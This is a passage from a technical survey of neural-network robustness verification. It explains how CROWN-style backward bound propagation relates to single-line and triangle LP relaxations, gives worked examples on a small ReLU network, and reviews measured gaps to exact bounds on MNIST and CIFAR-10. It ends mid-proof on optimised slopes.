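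The number of substitution steps depends on the network, so the automatic proof relies on an invariant stated by the user instead of going through the steps one by one. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas over numbers, checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one substitution preserves it. Each substitution adds a nonnegative multiple of a valid constraint, so the proof applies weak duality one step at a time.

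Handling arbitrary networks took further work. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, introduced ProveSound, which uses one symbolic network to represent every part of a network to which an analysis could apply, and passes the resulting finite problem to the solver. They report proofs for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer. The proofs cover the specification, which uses real numbers, and not the floating-point code of existing libraries. Neuton, a compiler by Singh and colleagues, partly closes this gap by turning such specifications into programs that run on whole layers at once, with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. They ran eight analyses on 32 networks, including four that nobody had executed before, two from earlier work and two of their own design.

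The 13-line specification differs from the 2019 DeepPoly because it omits the comparison of areas and always uses the flat lower line a ≥ 0 at an unstable neuron. The analysis is still sound, since α = 0 is a feasible slope. But its lower bound on the small network is 0, whereas DeepPoly's is 0.5, so it fails to prove that f is positive.

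## 2019–2020: When one backward pass reaches an LP optimum

The duality proof limits the backward pass from above, because no choice of slopes can lift its bound past the triangle LP optimum. Lyu and colleagues proved in 2019 that the pass also solves a linear program exactly. That program, the single-line LP, is weaker than the triangle LP because it has only one lower line per neuron:

minimise c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d over x, z and a, subject to

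- x in the input box, a⁽⁰⁾ = x, and z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k
- a = z for every active neuron, and a = 0 for every inactive one
- αz ≤ a ≤ s(z − l) for every unstable neuron
- l ≤ z ≤ u for every hidden neuron

Their Theorem 1 states that CROWN's bound is the optimum of this program under three conditions:

1. Each neuron has one line below its activation function and one line above it.
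2. The LP and CROWN use the same lines.
3. Self-consistency holds.

The third condition, self-consistency, requires every computation of l and u, including those for intermediate layers, to use the same pair of lines for a given neuron. For example, a first-layer neuron must keep the same pair when l and u are computed for the second layer, the third layer and the output. The sign test may still pick the lower line in one pass and the upper line in another. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all meet the condition when they compute every l and u by a full backward pass, because their slope rules depend only on l and u, not on the objective.

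The triangle's constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z together imply a ≥ αz, so the single-line LP allows every point that the triangles allow and usually more. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the propagation methods as dropping inequalities from the triangle LP until what remains is easy to solve. When the conditions of Theorem 1 hold, the backward pass solves the single-line LP exactly, so any gap between its bound and the triangle LP's comes from keeping only one lower line.

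### A feasible point with the same value

A lower bound equals the optimum if some feasible point attains it. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write out such a point for Fast-Lin and CROWN. The construction runs the choices of the backward pass forwards:

1. Take the linear function of x with which the pass ends, and let x* be its minimiser over the box: x₀ − ε in each coordinate with a positive coefficient and x₀ + ε in each with a negative one.
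2. Compute z⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x* + b⁽¹⁾.
3. Place each unstable a on the line that the sign test chose for it, which is αz for a nonnegative coefficient and s(z − l) for a negative one.
4. Compute the next layer's z from these values of a, and continue to the output.

Every inequality in the backward pass came from replacing some a by a line. At this point a lies on that very line, so all the inequalities are equalities and the objective equals the bound. For the small network with CROWN's slopes, α = 1, the points are these:

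| Objective | x* | z | a | Value at the point | Network's value at x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of f = 2a₁ + a₂ | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of h = a₁ − a₂ | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 1.75) | −2.25 | −1.5 |
| Maximum of f | (1, 1) | (3.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.75) | 8.75 | 8.5 |

In the first row a₁ is −0.5, which no ReLU can output. The single-line LP allows this value because at z₁ = −0.5 its lower line is at −0.5 and its upper line is at 0, so its minimum is 0.5. The triangle LP excludes the point because it requires a₁ ≥ 0, and its minimum is 1.

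### Why the point stays inside the intervals

The construction always gives the right value, but the point may be infeasible. If a sits on the lower line, it must also lie below the upper one, and the two lines can cross. Setting αz = s(z − l) gives the crossing at

z = −sl/(α − s).

The lower and upper lines cross at u when α = 1 and at l when α = 0. The crossing lies above u when α is strictly between s and 1, and below l when α is strictly between 0 and s. At α = s the lines are parallel and never meet. The lower line is therefore never above the upper line between l and u. Beyond the crossing it is above, so no value of a satisfies both constraints. CROWN and DeepPoly use only the slopes 0 and 1, so their lines cross at one end of the interval, and the constraints become infeasible immediately beyond that end.

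It remains to show by induction on the layers that z stays in [l, u]. In the first layer, l and u are exact and x* is in the box, so z⁽¹⁾ is inside its intervals and each a lies between its two lines. Now suppose that the point satisfies the constraints of all layers before layer k, and take one neuron in layer k. A backward pass through the earlier layers gives its l. The pass uses only the equations and lines of those layers, so l is a lower bound on z at every point that satisfies them, including points that no input produces. By self-consistency, the constructed point satisfies these same lines, so z ≥ l. The same argument with the upper pass gives z ≤ u. Between l and u the lower line is never above the upper line, so a lies between them and the induction continues to the last layer. The constructed point is therefore feasible and its value is the bound, which proves the theorem.

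The proof also shows that the constraints l ≤ z ≤ u are redundant under self-consistency. The theorem applies to every hidden neuron as well as to the output, so each l and u is the optimum of a single-line LP. The fixed-bounds and recursive versions of the single-line LP are therefore the same program, unlike those of the triangle LP.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the backward pass from the primal side, using Fourier–Motzkin elimination. This procedure removes a variable from a system of linear inequalities by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. In their version, the objective coefficient of a determines which of a's two bounds is binding, and the corresponding expression replaces a. Full elimination would also leave the condition that the lower bound not exceed the upper one, here αz ≤ s(z − l). The backward pass drops this condition, which is harmless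 because of self-consistency.

With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the dropped condition holds for every z. Zhu and colleagues interpret a relaxed neuron in this case as computing a = sz + δ, where an adversary picks δ anywhere between 0 and −sl. The relaxed network is then a linear network in which adversaries perturb the input and each unstable neuron independently, and the lower bound is the lowest output they can jointly produce. This bound equals the optimum of the single-line LP without the constraints l ≤ z ≤ u, for any valid intermediate bounds.

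### What breaks the condition

The induction only requires that, for every hidden neuron, a backward pass with the lines in use gives bounds within that neuron's recorded [l, u]. This is weaker than full self-consistency. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which loosely follows up *Fastened CROWN*, uses this weaker condition and allows the recorded bounds to come from any valid method. The argument still holds if the recorded bounds are wider than those from the backward pass, but it can fail if they are tighter.

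Take again the neuron z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2, fed by the two ReLUs of the small network. CROWN's passes give z₃ the interval [−1, 3.25], and its exact range is [−1, 3]. Suppose an exact solver has supplied u₃ = 3. The upper line becomes a₃ ≤ 0.75(z₃ + 1), and a backward pass for the maximum of a₃ gives

a₃ ≤ 0.75(a₁ + a₂ − 1) ≤ 0.75 × 4.25 = 3.1875,

because the first layer's upper lines let a₁ + a₂ reach 5.25. At the point that attains this value z₃ is 3.25, past the crossing at 3, and a₃ = 3.1875 lies below the lower line a₃ ≥ z₃. In the LP, z₃ cannot exceed 3, so the maximum of a₃ is 3. The pass misses the optimum by 0.1875. The exact solver's bound was still worth having, since with u₃ = 3.25 both the pass and the LP would have given 3.25. It improved the LP more than it improved the pass.

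Interval arithmetic can have the same effect, because it sometimes gives a tighter bound than a backward pass at a single neuron. In the variant of the network with both biases equal to 0.5, CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) is −1, while interval arithmetic gives 0. If a later neuron computes this sum and the verifier records the bound of 0, CROWN's lines do not reproduce it.

The condition also fails when a verifier picks slopes separately for each quantity it bounds, as the optimising methods of later years do. Suppose that it uses slope 1 in the first layer to compute l₃ = −1 and then slope 0.875 there for the final objective a₁ + a₂ − a₃. (An always-active second-layer neuron can carry the sum a₁ + a₂ forward.) With the interval [−1, 3.25] the upper line for a₃ has slope 13/17, about 0.765. Writing t for a₁ + a₂, the pass computes

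t − a₃ ≥ t − 0.765(t − 1) ≥ 0.971,

where the last step uses t ≥ 0.875, the smallest value that slope 0.875 allows. That value puts z₃ at −1.125, outside its recorded interval. The single-line LP contains z₃ ≥ −1, hence t ≥ 1, and its optimum is 1. So is the true minimum.

In both examples the backward pass returns a valid bound that does not equal the LP optimum. If a verifier also enforces self-consistency in the second example by recomputing l₃ with slope 0.875, the pass matches its LP again, but both bounds are then 0.875.

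### Tighter lines and looser bounds

By Theorem 2 of Lyu and colleagues, under self-consistency, replacing the lines that relax a neuron with tighter ones never loosens CROWN's bound on the output. A lower line is tighter than another on [l, u] if it is at least as high at every point of the interval, and an upper line is tighter if it is at least as low.

The constructed point gives a short proof that the tighter lines' bound is at least as large as the looser lines' bound. Only the looser lines' bounds on each z need to lie inside [l, u]. If the earlier layers of the point built for the tighter lines satisfy the looser constraints, the next z lies within the looser lines' bounds and therefore inside [l, u]. On that interval both tighter lines run between the two looser lines, so a satisfies the looser constraints too. The whole point is then feasible for the looser program. Its value is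 the tighter lines' bound, and no feasible value can be less than the looser lines' bound.

A line that is tighter on [l, u] can be the worse one when z leaves that interval. In the second example above, z₃ was −1.125 while l₃ was −1. The steeper upper line a₃ ≤ z₃ + 1 is valid. It is looser than 0.765(z₃ + 1) on the interval but lower to the left of −1. With the steeper line, the pass gives t − (t − 1) = 1, which is better than the 0.971 from the tighter line. When l₃ is −1.125, as slope 0.875 implies, both kinds of upper line give 0.875, in agreement with the theorem.

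Theorem 2 has a more serious limit for ReLUs, which is that it never ranks two lower lines αz with different slopes α between 0 and 1. The steeper line is higher for positive z and lower for negative z, so neither is tighter across an unstable neuron's interval. The theorem can be used to show that s(z − l) is at least as good an upper line as a steeper one through (l, 0), but not to choose among the lower lines of CROWN and Fast-Lin and a flat line. A smaller area between the upper and lower lines doesn't make them tighter in this sense, which is why the minimum-area rule could give −1 in the variant network, where the flat line gave 0.

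The same limit explains how tighter intermediate bounds could loosen CROWN's result. Narrowing [−3, 2.5] to [−1.5, 2.5] made the minimum-area rule switch the lower line's slope from 0 to 1, and neither line is tighter across the whole interval. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* avoids this problem by using slope 0 at every unstable ReLU, so narrowing an interval always gives lines at least as tight. With this rule, it proves that full CROWN passes give bounds at least as tight as using CROWN only for the last layer and a cheaper linear method before it, which in turn gives bounds at least as tight as the cheaper method alone. It also proves that a CROWN pass over intervals from interval arithmetic is never looser than interval arithmetic, which is itself CROWN with constant lines. The comparison with the cheaper linear method alone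 needs only that both methods use the same lines with nonnegative slopes, so it also holds for the minimum-area rule. The other two proofs do not carry over to that rule. The variant network is a counterexample to the comparison with interval arithmetic, since CROWN's lower bound of −1 is below the interval bound of 0.

### When the pass also reaches the triangle LP

The constructed point also tests whether a fixed-slope bound equals the optimum of the stronger program. If the point satisfies the triangle constraints as well, its value is both a lower bound and an attained value of the triangle LP. An unstable neuron on the upper line passes the test whenever its z is in [l, u]. For a neuron on the lower line, a = αz must be at least 0 and at least z, and this depends on the slope:

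- With α = 1, z must be zero or positive.
- With α = 0, z must be zero or negative.
- With α strictly between 0 and 1, z must be exactly zero.

The test is also necessary if it considers every possible point. There may be several, because the final linear function may have more than one minimiser and a neuron whose coefficient is zero may take any a in its triangle. By complementarity, an optimal point of the triangle LP must satisfy with equality every constraint that has a nonzero multiplier, and the points that do so are exactly the ones described here. The test succeeds in three situations.

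**No unstable neurons.** The relaxation is then exact at every neuron, and the pass gives the true minimum as well as the LP optimum.

If every unstable neuron has a negative or zero coefficient when the pass reaches it, the pass uses only upper lines, and the slopes α of the lower lines have no effect. The upper bound of 8.75 on f is an example, since maximising f means minimising −2a₁ − a₂. The intermediate bounds still matter in this case. The bound of 3.1875 on a₃ also used only upper lines, but its z₃ was outside its interval, and the triangle LP gives 3.

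The slopes in these two examples happen to be optimal. For h = a₁ − a₂, the backward pass with Fast-Lin's slope of 0.875 gives h ≥ 1.75x₁ − 0.4375 ≥ −2.1875. This bound doesn't depend on x₂, and setting x₂ = −0.5 makes z₁ = 0. For f, slopes 0.5 and 1 give f ≥ 2x₂ + 3 ≥ 1, and setting x₁ = −0.5 again makes z₁ = 0.

Both examples in the last case depend on a free input coordinate. With trained weights, the final coefficients are rarely zero, so x* is usually a single corner of the box, where a pre-activation is almost never exactly zero. Fast-Lin's slopes are strictly between 0 and 1 at every unstable neuron, so in practice its bound is looser than the triangle LP's whenever one of these neurons has a positive coefficient. CROWN matches the LP if, at each such neuron, z is positive when the slope is 1 and negative when the slope is 0. For f, this condition fails at the first neuron, where z₁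 = −0.5 and α = 1.

Reaching the triangle LP does not mean reaching the true minimum. For that, the constructed point must be a real run of the network. Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which they check by running the original network on x*: every unstable neuron on its upper line must have z equal to l or u, and every one on its lower line must have z = 0. Their example is the network

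−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂ − |x₁|

with inputs within 0.2 of (0.1, 0.42). The ReLUs of x₁ and −x₁ are unstable, with intervals [−0.1, 0.3] and [−0.3, 0.1], and both have coefficient −1. Their upper lines add up to 0.5x₁ + 0.15, so the pass gives

x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.15 ≥ 0.22 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.08.

At x* = (0.3, 0.22) the network's value is 0.22 − 0.3 = −0.08, the same number. One neuron's pre-activation is at its upper end and the other's is at its lower end, which is possible because one is the negative of the other. In the small network, z₁ and z₂ cannot both reach the ends that would maximize f, which leaves a gap of 0.25.

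Even when the network's value at x* differs from the lower bound computed by the backward pass, it is an upper bound on the true minimum. The true minimum therefore lies between the two values, which are 0.5 and 1.5 for f. Zhu and colleagues used the gap between these two values as a training penalty, and added a second penalty on the distance of each unstable pre-activation from the values that make the bound exact. Training with both penalties lowered the guaranteed error limit from 4.47% to 3.65% on a small convolutional MNIST network with perturbations of 0.1 per pixel, and from 53.19% to 51.52% on a small CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of 2/255. They found the second penalty more effective.

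### Stopping the pass early

The constructed point also settles when it can help to stop the backward pass at a hidden layer and insert the recorded intervals there.

Stopping a self-consistent backward pass at the pre-activations of layer k never improves its bound. The stopped pass minimizes a linear function, A⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁾ plus a constant, over the intervals [l, u]. The full pass returns the value of the same function at the constructed point, because from layer k onwards every a of that point lies on its chosen line. Since the pass is self-consistent, the point's z⁽ᵏ⁾ is inside the intervals, so the minimum over the intervals cannot be higher than the value from the full pass.

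Stopping at post-activations, however, can give a tighter bound if the recorded interval for a begins at 0, because the constructed point may have a = αz below zero, outside that interval. For the lower bound on a₁ alone, for example, a full pass with α = 1 gives a₁ ≥ z₁ ≥ −0.5, while stopping at once gives a₁ ≥ 0. This advantage disappears if α = 0 or if the recorded lower limit is αl, as in DeepPoly's original invariant, because the constructed a is always between αl and u. Early stopping at a ReLU's output thus makes up for the missing constraint a ≥ 0, one of the two lower edges that the single line replaced.

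Once a verifier has recorded a better limit obtained this way, self-consistency no longer holds, and later stops at pre-activations can help too. This happened in DeepPoly's example with CROWN's tie rule, where the recorded limit y₃ ≥ 0 was better than the lower bound of −2 that follows from the lines alone.

A verifier can also stop a backward pass early and substitute linear functions of x instead of intervals. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* calls this Relaxed-CROWN-v. Each pass goes back at most v layers, then substitutes the stored linear bounds of the layer where it stops. For m layers, this reduces the computation from order m² to order vm. With v = 1, the method is purely forward. The document proves that going further back never gives a looser bound than this forward method, if both use the same lines and the slopes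 are nonnegative.

The forward method can be looser for the same reason as the block summaries of Zhong and colleagues: both choose the bounding lines for a shared neuron before adding up its coefficients. In the small network, let p = a₁ + a₂ and q = a₁ − a₂ be two second-layer sums, so that p − q = 2a₂. With α = 1, the stored bounds are p ≥ 2x₂ + 3 and q ≤ 1.875x₁ − 0.125x₂ + 0.25, and subtracting them gives p − q ≥ −1.25. A full backward pass adds the coefficients first, so a₁ cancels and the bound is tighter, with p − q = 2a₂ ≥ 2z₂ ≥ −1.

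## 2019 onwards: Measurements of the gap to the LP optimum

Duality puts the bounds in order but does not give the distances between them. Three gaps separate a fixed-slope bound from the exact answer:

- the slope gap, between a fixed-slope bound and the fixed-bounds LP with the same l and u
- the interval gap, between the fixed-bounds LP and the recursive LP, whose l and u are tighter
- the relaxation gap, between the recursive LP and the exact answer

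We can show all of them by adding one neuron, a₃ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), to the small network and bounding a₃ from above.

| Method | Interval for z₃ | Upper bound on a₃ |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | [−2.25, 2.25] | 2.25 |
| Fixed-bounds LP | [−2.25, 2.25] | 2.21875 |
| Recursive LP | [−2.1875, 2.1875] | 2.1875 |
| Exact | [−2, 2] | 2 |

CROWN's slopes let z₃ reach 2.25, where the upper line 0.5(z₃ + 2.25) also equals 2.25. The fixed-bounds LP has the same upper line, but its first-layer triangles limit z₃ to 2.1875. The recursive LP keeps this limit and also draws the upper line from the tighter interval. The slope gap and the interval gap each contribute 0.03125 to the total excess of 0.25, and the relaxation gap contributes the remaining 0.1875.

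### Certified error on MNIST

In 2019 Salman and colleagues measured these gaps on trained networks. They ran LP-LAST (the fixed-bounds LP), LP-ALL (the recursive LP) and LP-GREEDY, which is Wong and Kolter's algorithm with parallel lines at every layer. The loosest bound in their comparison is therefore Fast-Lin's, not CROWN's.

They bounded the exact error from above and below. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient to look for a permitted input that changes the label, gave a lower bound, since every success counts towards the error. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver worked on the exact formulation with a one-hour limit. Where it ran out of time, the result was a range instead of a single number.

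The experiment ran around 100 million jobs and used more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take one machine about 11 days at ten seconds each.

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each method could not prove safe. The attack column gives a lower bound on the true percentage of unsafe images.

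| Network and training | ε | Attack | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500, adversarial | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100, dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
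| 2 hidden layers of 100, dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

Adversarial training means training on examples that PGD finds. The last two networks were trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, each at the ε shown.

For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, solving every linear program exactly lowers the certified error by 9.75 points, but the result is still 27 to 45 points too high. The slope and interval gaps together account for only 18% to 26% of LP-GREEDY's excess, depending on where the true error lies in the MILP range.

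This remainder appears even in the network with a single hidden layer. Its first-layer intervals are exact, so the interval gap is zero, but LP-ALL still fails to certify 60.14% of the images, while the true error is at most 30.81%. As with the small network's upper bound of 8.75, the cause is that the LP relaxes each ReLU separately.

For networks trained on the dual bound, LP-GREEDY is 3.87 points above the exact answer at ε = 0.1, and LP-ALL removes 1.08 of those points. At ε = 0.3, LP-GREEDY is 7 points too high and LP-ALL is only 0.32 too high, so nearly all of LP-GREEDY's looseness comes from its slopes and intervals. Salman and colleagues give this little weight because the gain is a few points on a network that is wrong more than half the time under attack. That is a fair judgement of usefulness, but the result also shows that the relaxation gap depends on the weights and that training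 can almost remove it. Li and colleagues similarly observe that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for networks with strong adversarial training, while most incomplete verifiers cannot.

### Certified radii

The second experiment separates the slope gap from the interval gap. Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify, and for the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. Because LP-ALL is so slow, they used only ten images per data set. These are mean radii on MNIST, in thousandths:

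| Hidden layers and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100, adversarial | 41.68 | 43.76 | 43.76 | 81.22 |
| 9 of 100, adversarial | 19.41 | 21.12 | 25.41 | 94.57 |
| 9 of 500, adversarial | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| 9 of 100, dual bound | 68.25 | 71.51 | 73.96 | 103.87 |

With two hidden layers, LP-LAST and LP-ALL certify the same mean radius. With nine layers of 500 neurons, LP-LAST certifies a mean radius 6% larger than LP-GREEDY does, and LP-ALL certifies one 30% larger than LP-LAST does. In deep networks, the interval gap is therefore much larger than the gap between LP-GREEDY and LP-LAST.

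These numbers measure the slope gap less precisely than their decimals suggest, because the search for the two LP methods stopped once its step fell below 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In 12 of the 27 MNIST rows, the LP-LAST mean is 1.05 times the LP-GREEDY mean, up to rounding, which probably reflects a single step of the search. On one randomly initialised CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST came out below LP-GREEDY, at 8.52 against 8.93. This is impossible in exact arithmetic, but the difference is within the search tolerance.

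Salman and colleagues summarise the attack's radii on MNIST as 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for ordinary and adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for training on the dual bound. The upper figure of 5 fits LP-ALL, but for LP-GREEDY the ratio of the mean radii reaches 7.1 on an ordinarily trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they report ratios of 1.5 to 2, with no clear dependence on the training method. All these ratios may overstate the relaxation gap, since a better attack could find a smaller adversarial perturbation.

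### CROWN against the LP

Lyu and colleagues compared the triangle LP with CROWN itself. They solved the LP recursively, so its gain over CROWN combines the slope and interval gaps. The table shows average certified ℓ∞ radii for ReLU networks. Sensorless Drive Diagnosis is a data set for detecting faults in electric motors.

| Data | Network | CROWN | Recursive LP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | 4 layers of 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2269 | 12% |
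| Sensorless Drive | 8 layers of 20 | 0.2094 | 0.2526 | 21% |
| Sensorless Drive | 12 layers of 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2740 | 37% |
| MNIST | 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0287 | 10% |
| MNIST | 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0245 | 34% |
| MNIST | 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 7% |

The gain again grows with depth, and the same happens for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations on the MNIST networks. These networks are tiny because the LP scales badly. With five layers of 100 neurons, the LP took 446 seconds per image, and with seven layers it did not finish within 10,000 seconds.

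These results call for some caution because Lyu and colleagues certify a radius by bounding the two classes' scores separately, which lowers the radii of both methods. Also, on one sigmoid network the LP's radius was 23% below CROWN's. They suggest that the solver may not have converged or that the random choice of samples caused fluctuations. If the two methods ran on different samples, the ReLU percentages contain some of the same noise, although the trend with depth is too regular for noise to explain.

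### Why depth widens the gap

A loose interval raises the upper line. Suppose l is too low and u too high by the same small amount δ. Differentiating s(z − l) shows that the line rises by sδ at z = l and by (1 − s)δ at z = u, and the rise varies linearly in between. For a₃ above, s = 0.5 and δ = 0.0625, so the line rises by 0.03125 everywhere, which equals the interval gap in the table.

A neuron in the next layer adds up these errors over all the inputs for which it uses upper lines, multiplying each error by the absolute value of that input's weight. If the total exceeds δ, the neuron's interval is looser than the ones before it, and the process repeats. Looser intervals can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds a triangle where the relaxation would have been exact.

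LP-LAST cannot undo this because it solves an LP only for the final objective and takes all the intervals as given, so it gains little on nine layers. LP-ALL tightens every interval, but each layer still has a relaxation gap, and these gaps accumulate in the same way. In the table of radii, for adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the ratio of the attack's radius to LP-ALL's rises from 1.9 with two layers to 3.7 with nine.

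### Two impressions from similar numbers

Lyu and colleagues and Salman and colleagues measured improvements from the LP of about the same size, although Lyu and colleagues' table makes the LP look valuable and Salman and colleagues conclude that it hardly helps. On Salman and colleagues' network with nine layers of 500 neurons, LP-ALL certifies a mean radius 37% larger than LP-GREEDY's, and the improvement on Lyu and colleagues' 12-layer network is also 37%. But Salman and colleagues divide by the attack radius, and on that scale the median gap falls only from 84.60% to 79.05%.

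Lyu and colleagues report no attack radius next to these figures, so their table cannot show how far the certified radii are from the true robustness radius. Someone deciding whether to keep working on layer-wise relaxations needs to know that gap, while someone choosing between CROWN and an LP solver needs the relative gain and the running time.

The "convex relaxation barrier" of Salman and colleagues combines a theorem that limits their framework with an empirical claim that this limit is far from the networks' true robustness in practice. The empirical claim rests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from 2019, with radii computed on ten images each. On MNIST, their results for networks trained on the dual bound are an exception. They also note that a loose bound need not be a problem for training, because interval arithmetic, which is looser still, had produced state-of-the-art verified accuracy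 when carefully tuned.

They trace the looseness to relaxing each ReLU over a box of independent intervals, computing those intervals recursively, and losing a little precision at every unstable neuron. Methods that relax several neurons jointly or split unstable neurons into cases fall outside the framework, so the barrier does not apply to them.

### Where the error arises

For a backward pass, the error at any given input has an exact formula. Let L(x) be the linear function with which the pass ends. Each substitution replaced some post-activation a by a line, which changed the value by the coefficient of a times the distance between the line and the ReLU. The sign test makes all these changes point the same way, so for every x in the box

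f(x) − L(x) = Σ |Â| · (distance between the ReLU and the chosen line at the true z),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons. For the lower bound on f with CROWN's slopes, take the minimiser of L, x* = (−1, −1). Neuron 1 has coefficient 2 and z₁ = −0.5, where the ReLU is at 0 and the line at −0.5, so it contributes 1. Neuron 2 has z₂ = 1.5, where the line and the ReLU coincide, and contributes 0. The total is the difference between f(x*) = 1.5 and the bound of 0.5. At the true minimiser, (−0.5, −1), both errors are 0.

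The minimum-area rule can pick poor slopes because only the distances at particular values of z count in the formula, each weighted by |Â|. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) formulates the error that back-substitution introduces and minimises it directly. It reports favourable results for a proof-of-concept tool against other verifiers that use back-substitution.

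With parallel lines the calculation is even simpler, because the upper and lower passes end with the same slopes. The distance between the two linear bounds is then the same for every input, and each unstable neuron contributes |Â| times the vertical distance −sl between its lines. In the small network this gives 2 × 0.4375 + 0.4375 = 1.3125, the difference between the constants 5.25 and 3.9375 in Fast-Lin's two bounds. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses an exact decomposition of the gap between bounds to decide which input or neuron to split next. Its networks have Bernstein polynomials as activations instead of ReLUs, but it also encloses each activation between parallel lines.

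*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) studies how weights, width, depth and the choice of lines affect the distance to the exact bound. It uses a general algorithm that starts from interval arithmetic and intersects its intervals with those from linear relaxations. Tang concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network, and the MNIST measurements are consistent with this. For the same architecture and ε = 0.1, LP-ALL is 2.8 points above the exact error after training on the dual bound and at least 27 points above it after adversarial training.

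*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) divides the looseness of bound propagation into geometric loss, from enclosing a layer's pre-activations in a larger set, and functional loss, from bounding the ReLUs over that set by a linear function. In the small network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that inputs can produce form a tilted square of area 8, while the box of independent intervals around it, [−0.5, 3.5]², has area 16. The upper bound of 8.75 on f is loose because of this extra area. Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, reduces functional loss but keeps the box.

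*SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives an example of how much a bound loosens when a box replaces an ℓ2 ball. The function is −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around zero. Bound propagation encloses the disc in the square [−1, 1]² and gets the lower bound −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1. With the same slopes, the constant can be raised from −1 to −0.707, because 0.5(|x₁| + |x₂|) is at most 0.707 on the disc. This raises the minimum of the lower bound over the disc from −1.707 to −1.414, which is the exact minimum of the function.

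With n neurons, the two constants are −n/2 and −√n/2, a ratio of √n. *SDP-CROWN* proves that, for a ball centred at zero, using the box loosens the constant by at most this factor. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the factor would be about 32.

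## 2020–2026: Closing the gap by optimising the slopes

The slope gap is the only one of the three that better multipliers alone can close, because the fixed-slope bound and the fixed-bounds LP use the same intervals and triangle relaxations. CROWN and DeepPoly choose each slope by a rule that ignores the objective. Later verifiers treat the slopes as variables and search for the values that give the best bound.

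### Sharing a weight between two constraints

As the duality proof showed, a slope α at an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient splits that coefficient, putting a fraction α on the constraint a ≥ z and 1 − α on a ≥ 0. Choosing slopes separately for each neuron and objective therefore allows every possible split.

For f = 2a₁ + a₂ in the small network, the pass ends with (2α₁ − α₂)x₁ + (2α₁ + α₂)(x₂ + 1.5), whose minimum over the square is

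J(α₁, α₂) = α₁ + α₂/2 − |2α₁ − α₂|.

This formula gives 0.5, as before, at CROWN's choice α = (1, 1). Its maximum is 1, the LP optimum, at α = (1/2, 1), where x₁ cancels and the backward pass ends with 2x₂ + 3.

The best slopes depend on the objective. For the lower bound on h = a₁ − a₂, the best α₁ is 0.875, which gives −2.1875, while α₁ = 1/2 gives −2.75. For f, however, α = (0.875, 1) gives only f ≥ 0.625. To get the best bounds, a verifier needs a separate set of slopes for the lower and upper bound of each quantity.

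### The best slopes attain the triangle LP

When l and u are fixed for every hidden neuron, the best backward-pass bound over all slopes in [0, 1] equals the optimum of the fixed-bounds triangle LP under two conditions. The constraints on the earlier layers must already keep each unstable neuron's z between its l and u, and the LP must contain only the equation a = z or a = 0 at each stable neuron.

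The proof is by induction on the number of hidden layers. With none, the objective is linear in x and the pass returns its exact minimum. With K hidden layers, hold the variables of the earlier layers fixed, and with them z⁽ᴷ⁾, and minimise over a⁽ᴷ⁾ alone. Each neuron can be treated separately:

- An unstable neuron with a coefficient c ≥ 0 drops to the bottom of its triangle and contributes c·max(0, z), which is the maximum of cαz over α in [0, 1].
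- An unstable neuron with c < 0 rises to the upper line and contributes cs(z − l).
- A stable neuron contributes cz or 0.

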